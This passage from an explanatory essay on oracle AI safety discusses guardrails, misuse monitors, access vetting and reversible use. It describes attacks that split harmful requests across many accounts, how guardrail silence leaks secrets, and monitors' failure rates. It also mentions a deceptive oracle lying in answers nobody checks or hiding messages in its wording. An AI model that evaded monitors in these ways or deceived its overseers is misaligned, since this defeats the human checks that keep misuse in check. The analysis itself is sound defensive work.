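They do offer a reason to prefer such agents, which is that the goal is in the scaffold's code, where people can read it, rather than hidden among a neural network's numbers. Lu and Bengio give the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the system installs it only if these estimates meet limits people have set. A similar check could stop the hospital's scaffold from sending patients two hours away, if the designers had thought to count this as harm.

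The guardrail is also part of the scaffold. Anyone who obtained the Predictor alone could write a different scaffold, with another goal and no guardrail, and the Predictor would answer the new scaffold's questions just as honestly.

### One answer at a time

An inquirer who combines truthful answers poses a further problem, because the guardrail evaluates each answer separately, based on how much releasing it would add to the risk if the rules for all other answers stayed the same. The designers may include earlier questions in the context, but the definition doesn't require them to.

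Small risks can add up even when every answer follows the guardrail's rule. Suppose α is 0.1 and the guardrail lets through 50 answers, each of which adds 0.09 to the log-odds of H. If the effects simply add, the total is 4.5, which raises a 1% chance of harm to about 48%.

Bengio and colleagues point out that many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect, so they assume that a perfectly honest Predictor, used behind the guardrail for the whole period, keeps the total risk within A_safe. The rule for single answers doesn't guarantee this, so designers have to check it for each use. They could divide A_safe among the answers, much as a database operator divides a privacy budget, but they would first have to show how the risks of separate answers combine. If honest answers add up to serious harm, the perfectly honest Predictor counts as dangerous, and training that works as intended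 will produce a Predictor very close to it.

A record of earlier questions could have helped in the case of the nurse who worked out the date of the fire drill. Let H be the event that someone outside the management learns the date. Her question about whether the fire officer will be in on Friday looks harmless on its own, but the record would show that she has already ruled out Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A good Predictor could also estimate how likely a nurse is to know what a drill requires, which a payroll auditor could not do. It would predict that answering "no" leads to H, and the guardrail would withhold the answer.

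But the guardrail would have allowed a "yes", because that would have left her with two possible days. If she knows how the guardrail works, she can therefore infer the date from its silence, just as the payroll auditor's refusal revealed a salary. A Predictor good enough to foresee this would estimate that withholding the answer makes no difference. The excess harm would then be close to zero, so the guardrail would release the answer.

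## What should a designer restrict, if not the form of the answers?

The hospital could have kept the date of its fire drill secret without shortening any answers. It could have let only managers use the oracle that week, blocked questions about the operating theatres, or kept the theatre schedule out of the oracle's data. These controls limit who can ask, what they can ask and what data the system has, but each makes the oracle less useful to honest users.

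The nurse was only curious, but a designer faces a harder problem when some users want to harm others, because an answer that protects one person may help someone else attack that person.

### Users with opposite aims

Mattsson and colleagues model this as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the possible moves and what each is worth, but finding the best strategy may take more computation than they can manage. The oracle has no such limit. Mattsson and colleagues prove that its advice can't meet all three of these conditions:

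- In every game, the defender learns enough to work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to work out his.
- The oracle doesn't know who is asking, so both players can get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

Suppose a hospital has one guard for two drug stores, and a thief will raid one of them. A raid costs $3,000 if store A is unguarded and $1,000 if store B is, and a raid on the guarded store costs nothing. The guard's best strategy is to choose a store at random each night, with a three in four chance of choosing A. The hospital then loses $750 on average whichever store the thief raids. The thief's best strategy is also to choose at random, with a one in four chance of raiding A, which costs the hospital $750 on average wherever the guard stands.

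The thief could do these sums alone for two stores, but with thousands, the hard part is working out which stores are worth guarding or raiding, and the guard's plan reveals that. The thief then only has to solve some linear equations, which the theorem assumes he can do. The proof covers almost all games of this kind. The result matters only if the thief couldn't have found his strategy without help, and that depends on an unproved conjecture about computation.

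Mattsson and colleagues also consider players who lack facts. In their example, two rivals, one of them the defender, each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets all of it, and otherwise each gets half. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, her average share rises to three quarters. If it tells both, her share is half again, so a public oracle doesn't help her.

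An operator can escape the theorem by giving up one of the conditions. The usual choice is to find out who is asking.

### Who may ask

OpenAI vets the users of GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide have had access since September 2026 through a trusted-access programme. Universities apply on behalf of a whole laboratory, according to *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists this vetted access as a safeguard alongside controls on the model's behaviour.

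Vetting users reduces how many people could misuse the answers and gives the operator someone to hold responsible. It doesn't stop a trusted user from passing answers on or working out something the operator wanted to withhold. The nurse was on the hospital's staff and would probably have passed any vetting.

An oracle could instead question its users. Someone who asks how to protect herself from a cruel colleague can usually describe what the colleague has done. Mattsson and colleagues point out that an attacker could invent such a story, or behave well for months to get one valuable answer. The method works only if the oracle can verify what people tell it, or if pretending takes more effort than the answer is worth.

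Restricting access does the most harm to the honest people it excludes. It also gives power to whoever chooses the users, since access to a very capable oracle is an advantage.

### Which questions, and how many

An operator who can't tell users apart can still choose subjects that help one side more than the other. Another of Mattsson and colleagues' games has four equally likely situations. In two, only the defender's choice affects the outcome, and in the other two, only the attacker's does. An oracle that reveals every situation helps both sides equally, and the defender wins half the time. If the oracle reveals only the situations where her choice matters, she wins three-quarters of the time. Similarly, the hospital's oracle could tell anyone how to lock a drug cupboard properly, but not which cupboards are unlocked.

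The operator should set rules about what the oracle will discuss before anyone asks it a question. Suppose an attacker doesn't know whether a defender is strong or weak, and would leave a strong one alone. An oracle that decides case by case how to help the defender will announce her strength whenever she is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that she is weak. In an example from Mattsson and colleagues, the defender's average payoff is 2 without the oracle and −3.5 with it. An oracle committed in advance to staying off the subject would not have harmed her.

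A proposal from 2012 would also involve more people in the decision. The operator would publish the questions beforehand and ask the oracle only those that a supermajority approved. If nine people vote and six have to agree, any four can block a question. Someone who notices that a set of harmless-looking questions would be dangerous in combination therefore has to convince only three others. This would make it hard for a small group to use the oracle for its own ends, but it wouldn't protect against a harmful aim that most of the voters share. Voting would also be too slow for a manager who needs to know how many beds will be free on Saturday.

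A quota on questions works much like a privacy budget. It does little to protect a secret as short as a date, and one heavy user can use up the questions colleagues need. But it keeps the record short enough to read. At two minutes per question, a safety officer could review 200 questions in most of a working day, while 20,000 would take months.

### What the system knows

An oracle can't reveal information that it doesn't have and can't work out. A narrow technical oracle might have a great deal of information about metals and none about the people who consult it. Limiting its information this way protects many secrets at once, and nobody has to predict which questions would expose them. It also makes manipulation harder, because the system can't tailor an argument to readers it has no information about.

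*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* expresses less confidence in this method for a superintelligent system, which could deduce a great deal from the wording of a question or from stray facts in its data. The operators could not tell how much they had revealed.

A narrow oracle also cannot give answers that draw on several fields. An oracle that knew only about fish oil could not have suggested it as a treatment for Raynaud's disease. A doctor who read its answers could still have made the connection, so the combination argument applies to narrow oracles too.

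### Monitoring a user's whole history

An operator can also look at how one person's questions fit together, which none of the controls so far requires. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that does this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. A filter scores every question for signs of harm, and the monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious questions, however old they are. Whenever the user asks something new, a language model reads this collection and judges whether the user is trying to misuse the system.

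They measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacker as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest user. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Looking at the history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large language model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one trained for the task. Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless questions. The nurse might not have needed this tactic. Her ten questions would fit in the collection, but if she had also asked hundreds of ordinary ones, nothing would have led the filter to keep those ten.

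Monitoring can work better if the operator also sees what the system does. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, collected about 6,200 records of AI agents at work. Monitors with access to the agents' actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on harmful tasks that users had split into innocent-looking requests. An oracle's operator has less evidence, because the oracle takes no actions and the steps that would reveal misuse happen in the inquirer's notebook or scaffold, where the operator usually can't see them.

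#### Separate accounts

A per-user history doesn't help against someone with many accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which a weaker AI model split hacking exercises into ordinary-looking engineering jobs and gave them to a stronger model through separate accounts. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but more than a third of them this way.

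Their defence groups similar requests from all accounts as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in it together. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, this defence caught between 81% and 87% of attacks, while a monitor that read each conversation separately caught 75% with a similar false alarm rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the defence caught 65.8% and the separate monitor 55%, and both wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues say that the method helps but doesn't solve the problem. Their testers found that renaming files could scatter an attack across several groups.

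The defence described in *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) ignores users' identities. It learns to recognise fragments of the same harmful goal, even when they concern different subjects, and compares each request with all earlier ones. In tests it detected more than 76% of harmful goals, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

Some of the same researchers later showed a limit of such methods. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imagine a service that receives three harmless-looking requests from three accounts. The accounts may belong to a single attacker who combines the answers, or to three strangers who will never meet. If the service receives exactly the same information in both cases, any rule it follows will treat the attacker and the strangers alike.

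The operator therefore has to choose between missing attacks and turning honest people away. When harmful and harmless requests are indistinguishable and the attacker gets one try at each request,

chance of a successful attack ≥ 1 − B/D,

where B is the number of harmless requests the operator is prepared to block and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. If D is 1,000 and B is 10, at least 99% of attacks will succeed.

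Experiments with 91 tasks gave much the same result. Sun, Zhao and colleagues allowed each defence to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same information the attacker needed, and at most 0.5% of unrelated harmless requests. All ten defences either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded with one try and all succeeded with two. TwinGate probably did better because its test was easier, with fewer honest users who wanted exactly the same pieces of information as the attacker.

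These results assume that the operator can't link the accounts, but sometimes it can. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. That is about 670 exchanges per account. Thousands of variations on the same prompt looked unusual, even though a single one could look ordinary. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and other technical data, and has since tightened its checks on new accounts.

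#### Several providers, and privacy

Someone can also split their questions between two companies' oracles, so that neither company has the whole history. Anthropic now shares technical signs of coordinated activity with other AI laboratories and cloud providers, and in some of these cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. But sharing signs of fraud is very different from sharing what people ask. If a company shared its users' questions, it would be hard to trust it with one about an illness or a divorce.

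Monitoring also achieves little unless someone acts well on the result. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose account its systems had flagged for possible violence, but it didn't refer her to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The following February she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't discover the second account until the police had named her.

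A company could link accounts more reliably by checking everyone's identity documents. It would then hold a record of what each named person had asked, which thieves would want to steal and governments might want to see. A company that reported more of its users to the police would also report more innocent ones.

### Acting only on answers that people can check and undo

A team can also take precautions after the oracle has answered, by acting only on answers it can check and only in ways it can reverse.

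Checking every answer may take too long. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then testing a random sample of perhaps a thousand answers. The testers must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could predict which answers they would test might lie in the others. If all thousand are correct, the testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. That may be good enough for routine work, but a sample of this size would miss a single lie among a hundred thousand answers 99% of the time.

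Restricting the oracle's answers to reversible uses limits the damage from errors that get through. If the manager opens a ward on the oracle's advice and it goes badly, she can close it again, but she can't take back a drug that a patient has swallowed. Knowledge can't be taken back either. The hospital could move its fire drill to another day, but it can't make the nurse forget a diagnosis. This precaution therefore does a lot to limit what happens when a team follows bad advice, but almost nothing to limit what its members learn. It also takes time and rules out questions whose answers nobody can test without taking the risk.

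### An oracle for a materials laboratory

These controls work better together. Suppose a laboratory wants a coating that will stop surgical instruments from corroding, and has an oracle that could design one. It might set things up like this:

- Six named researchers may ask questions. The operator keeps one record for all of them, since they will discuss the answers anyway.
- They may ask about the composition, properties and manufacture of coatings, and nothing else. Together they get 20 questions a day.
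- The oracle has data on metals and ceramics, but none on the laboratory, its staff or its computers.
- Every Friday a safety officer from outside the team reads the week's questions and answers together, and considers what someone could make with them.
- The team tests every recommended coating on small steel plates before using it on anything else.

A researcher asks an oracle which coating would last longest in a steriliser. The oracle replies with a recipe, an expected lifetime and its reasons. The team coats ten plates and puts them through hundreds of rounds of steam and salt water, beside ten plates with the current coating. If the newly coated plates rust, the team throws them away. If they do well, the team tries the new coating on instrument trays, where it can go back to the current one without harming a patient.

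This arrangement still has weak points. A coating might pass every test but start to flake after five years. A researcher might want a recipe for something harmful that falls within the permitted subject, since some coating processes use poisonous chemicals. The safety officer might be tired or not know enough chemistry. The team can also combine the answers with information from journals or another company's AI, and none of that appears in the record.

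The table compares this arrangement with two that are open to the public.

| Arrangement | What a deceptive oracle could do | What inquirers could do | What the operator can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text to anyone | Persuade readers or hide messages in its wording | Ask for a whole plan at once, or assemble one from parts | Single answers, and histories if it can link accounts | Few limits on misuse |
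| "Yes" or "no" to anyone | Lie, or send a slow message through any choice it has over its answers | Assemble a plan from many answers, using several accounts | Single answers easily, but what they add up to only if it can link accounts | No explanations, and many questions for each result |
| Full answers to six researchers, with logged questions | Persuade the team or hide a flaw in a design | Misuse or pass on what they learn | The team's whole record, and the designs it tests | Outsiders get nothing, and reviews and tests take time |

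The laboratory may limit the effects of its answers better than the public yes-or-no oracle does, even though it releases more information. If 10,000 people each ask the public oracle ten questions a day, it gives out at most 100,000 bits, while the laboratory's twenty answers of 2,000 characters each, at eight bits a character, come to 320,000. But the laboratory's answers go to six people whose names and purpose the operator knows, and an officer can read a week of them in a morning. The public oracle's answers go to 10,000 strangers, any of whom might be working with others, and nobody could read its 700,000 questions a week.

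The right restriction depends on what the operator fears most. A brilliant and hostile oracle could more easily persuade six people who read its explanations every day than people who see only "yes" or "no". A dishonest researcher would also get a recipe much faster from full answers. The laboratory could reduce both risks by asking for an explanation only where it needs one, and otherwise for a number or a formula.

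### Are oracles still worth building?

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that containing an oracle should be simpler than making a general AI safe, partly because people with opposed values could agree on what a safe oracle does. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that imperfect precautions are still worth having. A box that keeps a system away from factories blocks many ways of escaping, and designers can add other controls. The paper also warns that people might come to depend on an oracle so heavily that they wouldn't dare switch it off.

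The argument about opposed values weakens once the designer restricts who may ask questions and which subjects they may ask about. People who agree on how an oracle should behave may still disagree on both points, and the most effective controls against misuse require someone to decide them.

Critics reply that any restriction that makes an oracle safer also makes it less useful, so competition favours less restricted oracles, just as it favours agents over tools. Mattsson and colleagues also expect commercial pressure against deliberately weakened advice, but they think developers might accept the disadvantage if economic and political conditions are favourable.

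The critics are right about short answers. They are also right wherever honest and dishonest users need the same fact, and the limit Glukhov and colleagues proved on useful answers confirms this. But the loss to users depends heavily on what the designer restricts. A yes-or-no rule would deprive the materials laboratory of most of what it wants, while a rule that keeps strangers out would deprive it of almost nothing. GPT-Rosalind suggests that a company can sell a model with restricted access, since OpenAI charges for it and still chooses who may use it. It is weaker evidence for oracles, because OpenAI also supplies software that lets the model run research tools.
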